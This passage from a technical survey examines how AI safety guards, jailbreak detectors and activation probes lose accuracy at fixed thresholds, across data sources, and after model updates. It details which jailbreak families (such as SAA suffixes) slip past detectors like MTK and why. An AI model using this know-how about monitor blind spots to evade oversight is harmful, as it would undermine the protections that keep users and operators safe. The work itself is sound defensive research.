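Reasoning also removes much of the information that the mean uses. With GPT-4o, it reduced the average standard deviation of the rating probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons in which the judge rated responses. These experiments tested preferences rather than harm, but they suggest that a guard's mean rating would work best if the guard gave the rating without reasoning first.

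### Scoring without reasoning, or with both

Switching off reasoning is the remedy that takes the least compute and, in tests by Chegini and colleagues, was usually the most effective one at a strict FPR. An instruction can recover some of the loss while keeping the reasoning. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its TPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% FPR. But overall, models still did better at this FPR without reasoning.

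Chegini and colleagues also averaged the two scores with equal weight. The reason this can work is simple if the score with reasoning is always 0 or 1. With s for the score without reasoning, the combined score is

(1 + s) / 2 if the verdict after reasoning is "unsafe", and s / 2 if it is "safe".

The verdict after reasoning places each text in the upper or lower half of the score range, and s orders the texts within each half, which breaks the ties. A threshold of 0.8 flags a text only if the verdict after reasoning is "unsafe" and s is at least 0.6. If s is at least 0.6 for 9 of the 20 tied harmless texts and 700 of the 850 tied harmful ones, the FPR is 0.9% and the TPR is 70%.

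Chegini and colleagues ran both modes on every text, which takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone. But at a threshold of 0.8, a text with s below 0.6 can't be flagged whatever the result of the reasoning, so a system could compute s first and skip the reasoning for those texts.

Combining the two modes raised QwQ-32B's TPR at an FPR of 1% on CovidQA, a hallucination test set, to 79.2%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning and 70.6% with reasoning alone. The combination helped much less on safety, where the average TPR for each of the five general models tested was between 3.1 percentage points lower and 1.3 points higher than without reasoning. It was more accurate than scoring without reasoning for four of the five, so it may suit an operator who uses the same guard at both a strict threshold and the default one.

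### Where reasoning still does better

Saturated scores are not a problem when a system needs only one default verdict and can accept the false positive rate that comes with it. The hallucination detector Lynx-8B was 11 points more accurate with reasoning, a large gain for a system that generates a new answer whenever it detects an error. Reasoning can also remove false flags. Llama 3 8B, used without fine-tuning, wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered immediately. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. But its average accuracy on safety fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, apparently because it missed more harmful texts.

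Reasoning can help even at a strict FPR if it produces very few false flags. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of correct answers at its default threshold, so reaching an FPR of 1% required only a small threshold adjustment.

The kind of input matters too. GuardReasoner-VL had a higher F1 than ResponseGuard on prompts, 78.7 against 75.9, mostly because of image-only prompts. Na suspects that the image-reading component limits both guards, but also expects reasoning to help with prompts with ambiguous intent and rules that take several steps to apply. He suggests reasoning once about the prompt, then checking the response without reasoning. Written reasoning also gives a moderator something to check, even if it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its verdict.

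*AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to choose when to reason. A saturated probability can't show which texts need reasoning, so the training compares the guard's verdicts with and without it. The guard gets a reward of 1.5 when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and a penalty of 1.25 when reasoning overturns a right one.

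## Jailbreak detectors moved from test prompts to real users

Some jailbreak detectors use the chatbot's internal calculations as it processes a prompt, instead of using a separate guard model. Their developers usually set a threshold on a public collection of harmless prompts and report how many attacks score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether such thresholds still work on messages from real users. They studied four detectors on four open chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters), using published prompts from twelve families of jailbreaks.

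### What the detectors measure

HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, the changes that training on it would make to the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. A linear probe learns from labelled examples to separate harmless from harmful prompts.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present MTK, the detector that the study examines most closely, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. It needs a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts all 1,600 by how far their activations are from those of the new prompt, then averages the positions of the k nearest harmless ones. If mⱼ harmful prompts are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one,

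average position = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ.

With k = 10, the average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and 8.5 if three harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one. An isolation forest, an algorithm that finds unusual data points, then scores how much the sequence of averages from all layers differs from those of harmless prompts. MTK therefore measures how unusual a prompt is, which is not quite the same as how harmful it is.

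The researchers added windowed perplexity as a baseline. It measures how improbable each stretch of the text is, rather than signs of harm inside the model.

### From Dolly to ToxicChat

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold at the 95% quantile of the detector's scores for 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The target FPR is therefore 5%, and about ten of the 200 score above the threshold. They then applied each threshold unchanged to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. These are the realised FPRs:

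| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Out of a million harmless messages, a detector would wrongly flag 50,000 at the target rate and 236,000 at MTK's rate on Llama 2.

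A threshold set on only 200 prompts would miss its target somewhat even if ToxicChat prompts resembled those in Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly raise the realised FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. When they set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples of the same size, the realised FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The difference therefore came from the kind of prompt, and more Dolly prompts would not have removed it.

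The Dolly thresholds also exceeded the target on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, in 19 of 20 cases. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks can't explain the result. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than the Dolly thresholds did, and those set on WildChat worked better on ToxicChat, though neither transferred exactly.

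This is partly because Dolly supplies 300 of MTK's 800 harmless reference prompts, and the linear probe was trained on the same 800. Other Dolly prompts resemble these and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity, which don't use those reference prompts, also exceeded the target on all four models.

The original MTK results seem sound for the prompts used to obtain them. Zhang and colleagues also set the threshold on 200 Dolly prompts and report a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues got a similar result, catching 92.9% of prompts from one attack family on Llama 2 with an FPR near 5% on new Dolly prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used ToxicChat in their main evaluation, but their published code omits the step that sets the threshold for that test, so Tehabsim and colleagues couldn't repeat it exactly.

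Testing on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods, did not reveal the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues applied their Dolly thresholds to these prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of them, while another detector, SelfDefend, flagged 55%. But a quarter of the prompts in MTK's bank of harmless references are of this kind, so the 2% is weak evidence of how MTK handles types of prompt that the bank doesn't contain.

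Dolly is harder for some detectors. One version of the detector in *SALLIE* (2026), which also reads a model's hidden states, had an FPR of 6% on text, although its developers had limited it to 0.1% on validation data. Most of its false flags came from Dolly and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

### Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the other 500. This largely corrected the FPR, which fell to between 3.2% and 5.4% for MTK. But MTK's mean TPR over the twelve attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that also flagged far too many harmless messages.

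The mean also hides large differences between families. These are some of MTK's results with the new thresholds:

| Attack family | Model | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge | Llama 2 | 0.895 | 54.8% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |

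On Llama 2, SAA has a higher AUROC than JailJudge but a much lower TPR. On Llama 3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts despite an AUROC of 0.918. If harmless and harmful scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, the TPR would be

TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α is the target FPR. An AUROC of 0.918 would then give a TPR of about 63% at an FPR of 5%. The real scores are closer to the constructed example in which a small tail of harmless texts outscored every harmful one.

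The SAA scores on Llama 2 are mostly in a narrow band just below the threshold. MTK caught 11.4% of these prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. On 500 harmless test prompts, that is a difference of only 11 false flags (38 instead of 27). A threshold set on 1,000 prompts has an FPR with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a different sample could have led to a very different TPR. An operator who knew about this family of attacks might accept the higher FPR, which would add 22,000 false flags per million harmless messages.

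The published SAA prompts all make the same request, so the researchers also tested the jailbreak on 850 different requests. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffix that the jailbreak adds and 96.9% without it. A possible reason is that, on every model except Mistral, SAA prompts have fewer harmful reference prompts ahead of their nearest harmless ones than ordinary harmless prompts do. By that measure they look unusually harmless, and the isolation forest scores them as only moderately unusual.

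### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

At a target FPR of 1%, the detectors missed most attacks. These are the mean TPRs over the twelve families:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
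| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

The thresholds roughly met the target, with actual false positive rates between 0.4% and 2.0%. No detector that reads the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest mean AUROC of any detector, 0.962 on Llama 3, but it caught only 17.4% of attacks there, fewer than half as many as the linear probe.

Some of these misses are ranking failures. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3, so an SAA prompt scores below a random harmless prompt about 91% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch these attacks would flag most harmless prompts. Reversing the scores would help with SAA but worsen detection of the other attack families, where the average AUROC is about 0.64.

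MTK's misses on SAA are operating-point failures. It ranks most of the attack prompts above most harmless ones, but a few harmless prompts score so high that no threshold catches many attacks at a low FPR. Such failures were common. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20%. Nine still did with SAA excluded.

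A second detector can fill some of these gaps. Windowed perplexity is little better than chance overall, with a mean AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at the 1% FPR target. An operator could combine it with MTK by setting each threshold for a 0.5% FPR, which would keep the combined FPR at or below 1% if neither detector exceeded its target.

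Changing MTK's reference prompts can also help, although it may make other attacks harder to detect. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA and resetting the threshold at 5% raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the mean for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts had almost no effect. On Mistral, adding the SAA-like references lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the mean for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

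Even a random choice of references can change MTK's results. When the researchers drew new reference banks for Mistral and kept everything else fixed, MTK's TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% on the same prompts. MTK's published configuration was also favourable. In a comparison across about 50 random seeds, that configuration had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2.

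The four chat models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, and an attacker who did adapt them would probably evade detection more often. The labels are also imperfect. WildChat's harmless labels come from an automatic process, and in a manual check, only 3 of 40 replies labeled harmful by HarmBench met a stricter standard of usable harm. The TPRs therefore measure the share of attack prompts a detector catches, which may differ from how much harm it prevents. The researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and they had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama 2, so the figures don't rank the detectors fairly.

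### Testing on a dataset left out of training

In these experiments, a detector could rank attacks well and still have a poor threshold. The ranking can also get worse on new data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include jailbreaks, harmful requests, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in emails or other material that a model processes.

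In ordinary cross-validation, a developer divides the examples into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this with each part. Every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which removes a whole dataset, trains on all the others, and scores the one left out. After merging two similar datasets, Fomin repeated this for each of the remaining 17 and pooled the scores:

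| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama 3.1, AUROC was 0.997 on separate test examples from familiar datasets, so holding out individual prompts did not reveal the drop. The pool combines scores from 17 differently trained probes, so some of the drop may come from offsets between their scores rather than from worse ranking within each dataset.

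### How a classifier learns to recognise datasets

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. One of the harmless sets consists of company emails from Enron. A probe can learn to label these emails harmless from their format, without detecting intent. This works perfectly in cross-validation, because the test emails have the same format. It may fail on another company's emails, or on a malicious email that looks like one of Enron's.

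The activations contain enough information for this. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that probes can learn to detect something other than harmfulness. The researchers replaced the harmful content of test prompts with harmless content but kept the phrasing, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the harmless prompts made from one dataset. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, its accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned to flag a style of question common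 in the malicious training data.

It is less clear how much of the drop in Fomin's tests comes from the classifier recognising datasets. Fomin identified 14 features whose weight in the classifier fell by at least half when one particular dataset was missing from training. Removing them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the drop. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points overall. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks on AI agents. These directions seem to contain information about harm as well, just as the mean scores of reward models contain information about the quality of answers.

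### What a shared threshold costs

At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe on Llama 3.1 had a different FPR on each of the five harmless datasets:

| Left-out dataset | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron | 17.4% |

Dolly was the easiest dataset, as it was for most of the jailbreak detectors. An operator who tested the probe only on Dolly would expect 4,000 false flags per million harmless messages, but at the rate measured on the Enron emails there would be 174,000. The TPR varied even more, from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, the dataset of attacks on AI agents.

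Fomin also found the threshold with the highest F1 on each dataset that contains both malicious and harmless prompts. The best thresholds ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset, which contain prompt injections, to 0.73 for jayavibhav, which contains jailbreaks and other attacks. Using 0.5 instead lowered the F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 points on deepset, but by less than one point on jayavibhav. When Fomin pooled all the datasets, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

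These differences come partly from the mix of prompts in each dataset, not only from offsets in the scores. About 95% of the prompts in BIPIA are malicious, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.976. A very low threshold therefore gets a high F1 on BIPIA even if the scores are uninformative. The result for deepset, where 37% of the prompts are malicious, is better evidence that the scores are too low for some kinds of input. The pooled optimum of 0.01 doesn't indicate a good threshold for a chatbot either, because nearly half of the pool is malicious and F1 gives little weight to false flags in such a mix.

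Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate (FPR) is more useful to an operator. With a shared threshold that flagged 3.0% of the harmless data, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. At an FPR of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.4%, while Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, caught 48.5%. Which detector is better therefore depends on how many false flags an operator can accept.

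Even this comparison may overstate the probe's performance, because Fomin set its thresholds on the same harmless datasets used to measure the FPR. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, uses the same procedure and notes that it favours the detectors.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise another common practice, tuning a separate threshold for each test dataset. They choose one threshold with an FPR of at most 1% and apply it to all 16 of their benchmarks, which matches how an operator would use a detector. But the threshold comes from cross-validation on those benchmarks, so the main test doesn't show how well the threshold would work on prompts from a new source.

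David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improve ranking on new datasets without using a larger detector. They add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it, and train the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average AUROC on left-out datasets by 3.8 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6 points, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the named categories. David and Fomin describe the gain as "a ranking improvement, not recalibration". An operator who adds the instruction therefore still has to set a threshold, preferably on harmless messages from the system's own users.

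## Thresholds kept after the underlying model is updated

A probe reads the activations of one particular language model, so a new version of that model can change the probe's scores even for the same prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini. An operator who replaces the model can keep the old probe and its threshold or train a new probe, which requires running labelled prompts through the new model. Keeping the old probe and threshold saves that work, but a text that used to score below the threshold may now score above it, as can also happen after an update to Perspective API.

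The score of a linear probe is

s(x) = w · z(x) + b,

where z(x) stands for the activations on prompt x, rescaled with means and standard deviations from the old model, and w and b are the values the probe learned in training. After an update, only z(x) changes. If the update adds the same vector d to z(x) for every prompt, every score changes by w · d. The AUROC stays the same, but the threshold can now flag a very different share of the harmless prompts.

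### Judging old probes by AUROC

Research on reusing probes has mostly looked at ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and personal information. He then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. With several layers and random seeds for each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan used three criteria, fixed before the main run:

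- A probe is eligible for the analysis if its AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update.
- It has a "big drop" if the update lowers its AUROC by 0.05 or more.
- It has an "operational failure" if its AUROC after the update is below 0.70.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, caused a large drop in AUROC in only 1.9% of comparisons and no operational failures. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, caused a large drop in 43% of comparisons and an operational failure in 14%. Probes for personal information degraded most. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still contained most of the information, but the old probes no longer detected it correctly.

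Other updates affect probes by different amounts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that standard probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after LoRA or quantized LoRA fine-tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved probes from four base models to chat and reasoning models trained from them. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused in these model families.

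An unchanged AUROC doesn't show that the old threshold can be reused. Duan also recorded the TPR at an FPR of 1%. For the probes that detect harmful prompts, it fell by a median of 10 percentage points, although their median AUROC fell by only 0.024. But the threshold that gives a 1% FPR is chosen separately for each model, so this result doesn't show how many harmless prompts the old threshold would flag.

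### Error rates at the old threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, directly measured the error rates at the old threshold. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the updated model. The study covers 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters, seven in phase 1 and nine in phase 2. Two of the phase 1 updates were tested on two datasets, which makes 18 combinations of an update and a dataset.

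A threshold chosen to give a 1% false positive rate (FPR) depends heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers use to set it. They therefore split these prompts at random into one set for choosing the threshold and another for measuring the FPR, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results.

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine combinations in phase 1. In phase 2 it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

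| Update | Phase | FPR after / FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat model | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
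| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned model | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 2 | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The first row, which uses the Aegis 2.0 dataset, shows the largest rise. The average FPR went from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false flags per million harmless prompts. (The table's 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 combinations. All 18 probes were still good by Duan's criteria.

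The TPR rose in every combination where the FPR at least doubled, so those probes caught more harmful prompts but also raised many more false flags. The update of Mistral's chat model did the opposite and halved detection. An operator who looked only at AUROC could not distinguish these cases from each other or from an update that changed nothing.

The problem also occurred when Shire and Kim replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. The false positive rate (FPR) still at least doubled in seven of the nine phase 1 combinations. Differences in hardware don't explain the increase, since running the same Mistral weights on another type of GPU changed the FPR by at most 0.3% of its value.

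### What the researchers predicted in advance

Shire and Kim recorded many predictions as dated entries in their code repository, but these did not include the counts of doubled and halved FPRs. They chose the limits of 2 and ½ after seeing the first phase 1 scores, and first sorted the 18 combinations by these limits after all the scores existed. They fixed the rule for choosing the phase 2 updates before they had any evaluation scores for that phase. No written rule for choosing the phase 1 updates survives.

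The difference between eight in nine and three in nine does not establish that updating a chat model is safer than moving from a base model to a chat model, because the two phases differed in other ways. In phase 1, both models received the bare prompt, even when the new one was a chat model. In phase 2, each chat model received the prompt in its usual chat format. Phase 1 also relied mainly on Aegis 2.0, while phase 2 used only WildGuardMix.

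Three phase 2 updates changed the format or the standard system text along with the model, including both updates that at least doubled the FPR. The main analysis averaged activations over the user's message. When probes instead read only the last position of the formatted prompt, no phase 2 update doubled the FPR, and two of the three updates with a changed input cut it by at least half. Those probes sometimes read different layers too, so the position alone may not explain the difference.

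A separate experiment gives better evidence that the kind of training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on either ordinary instructions from Alpaca or safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After 25 training steps, the FPR missed its target by an average factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca and about 10 with the safety data (geometric means over the model's layers). The researchers had predicted that the safety data would do more damage and that damage would grow with more training, but it was largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

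### A shift and a change in spread

Two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores, explain most of the change in the FPR. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is then 2.326. If an update raises the mean by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above it, and the FPR rises to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, the distance shrinks to

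(2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations,

and the FPR rises to 6.4%. A fall of 0.5 in the mean, with no change in spread, would reduce the FPR to 0.24%.

An update can change the TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold without changing the AUROC. Suppose the harmful prompts' scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the update turns every prompt's score x into 0.5 + 1.2x. The AUROC stays at 0.983, but at the old threshold the TPR rises from 75% to 93% and the FPR rises from 1% to 6.4%. The updates that at least doubled the FPR show the same pattern.

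Shire and Kim's two-moment model applies this idea to real scores without assuming that they are normally distributed. With μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for those after it, the model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the threshold.

All three registered predictions about the two-moment model held in phase 2. Across 63 combinations of an update and a layer, the modelled change in the FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of cases. Shifting the scores without changing their spread was that close in 73.0%. These figures make both methods look better than they are, because the FPR barely changed in most cases. Among the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close enough in 17 and the shift alone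 in 9. The model also uses the mean and spread of the same scores it is used to explain, so it doesn't predict the effect of an update in advance.

The normal example also shows why the results depend on the target FPR. For a target of 5%, the threshold is 1.645, and the same shift and wider spread raise the FPR to 17%. That is 3.4 times the target, compared with 6.4 times for a target of 1%, although the increase adds more false flags in total. In the study, the FPR doubled in five of the 18 combinations when thresholds were set for 5%, and in ten when they were set for 1%.

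### Checks that need no new labels

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the new model and count how many score above the old threshold. When the expected count is ten, chance alone often moves it by three or more.

Shire and Kim's alternative uses all the scores. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update, then treats both sets as normally distributed. The estimated change in the FPR is

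G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where T is the threshold and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most ½. In the example with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, G is 6.4.

The researchers compared several checks on 156 combinations of an update, a dataset and a layer from phase 1. They counted a combination as damaged if its FPR on other harmless prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half, which was true of about 103 on average:

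| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's criteria for AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two combinations. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a general test for changed scores, detected slightly more of the damage than the other methods but also flagged almost half of the harmless updates. The direct count and the estimate performed about equally well with the usual 1,000 stored prompts. With only 200 prompts, about two of which scored above the threshold, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than the count.

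Comparing the two models' activations directly is less useful, because activations can change very little overall and still move along the one direction the probe uses. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity measure that equals 1 for equivalent activations, yet this update more than tripled the FPR.

The stored prompts also have to include the kinds of text that matter, such as harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, the share of such prompts in XSTest that a middle-layer probe scored above the old threshold rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. An operator who had stored only ordinary requests would not have measured this increase.

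### Resetting the threshold

If the FPR has moved, the operator can keep the probe unchanged and use the same run to set a new threshold that 1% of the stored prompts' new scores exceed. In phase 1, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine combinations.

Those averages cover many random splits of the data, and a single threshold reset is less exact. The realised FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an operator who aims for 1% can expect roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, and sometimes more.

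The reset also works only for prompts like the stored ones, as with the jailbreak detectors whose thresholds were set on curated instructions. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study in which resetting the threshold after a model update restored the FPR only when the harmless prompts came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. They also show that someone who can tamper with the stored prompts or the update itself can make such checks and repairs fail.

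One method that needs no labels uses live traffic instead of stored prompts and sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as the old one. However, the TPR can fall if harmful messages become more common while the operator is switching models. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, the TPR is 40% and the FPR is 1%, so the probe flags 1.39% of traffic. If harmful messages rise to 5% of traffic during the switch, a threshold that still flags 1.39% can catch at most 1.39/5, or 28%, of them. When Shire and Kim tested this situation on Aegis 2.0, the TPR fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

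Duan recommends a different repair, realignment, which also needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a function that maps the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe works on them. In his test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried realignment with the old threshold, the AUROC stayed high, but the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine phase 1 combinations with one way of fitting the function and in six with another. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure its FPR.

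Harmless prompts alone can't be used to measure how many harmful prompts the probe catches after an update. When the probe was moved from Mistral's base model to its chat model, its true positive rate (TPR) on Aegis 2.0 rose from 39.6% to 79.1% with the old threshold, then fell to 35.1% after the threshold was reset. On WildGuardMix, the same update and reset lowered the TPR from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven phase 1 combinations, the TPR after the reset was close to or above its value before the update.

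An operator can also keep some labelled harmful prompts and run them through each new model to measure the TPR. With 200 prompts, the margin of error for a TPR near 40% is about seven percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal a fall like the one from 73.8% to 36.5% in Mistral's chat model, but it could miss a fall from 39.6% to 35.1%.

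## Thresholds on answers while they are being written

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waited for the complete text would delay the whole answer, so some filters rescore the text after every token (a word or part of a word) and stop the answer as soon as a score reaches the threshold. A single answer can then have thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm.

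### How false alarms add up

Suppose each token of a harmless answer has a chance p of scoring above the threshold. For an answer of n tokens,

chance of a false alarm ≤ n × p.

If each token's score has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of crossing the threshold on a harmless answer, a 1,000-token answer has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the scores were independent, the chance would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.995%. In practice, neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together because they depend on almost the same text. If high scores come in runs of 20, the average number per answer is still 0.01, but only 0.05% of answers contain any.

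The limit also grows with length, from 0.1% for 100 tokens to 10% for 10,000. A fixed threshold can therefore be much stricter for long answers than for short ones. An operator can set the threshold directly from complete harmless answers by recording the highest score in each and choosing a value that only the target share of these maxima exceeds. This method accounts for dependence between neighbouring scores, but it works only if answers in use are about as long as those used to set the threshold.

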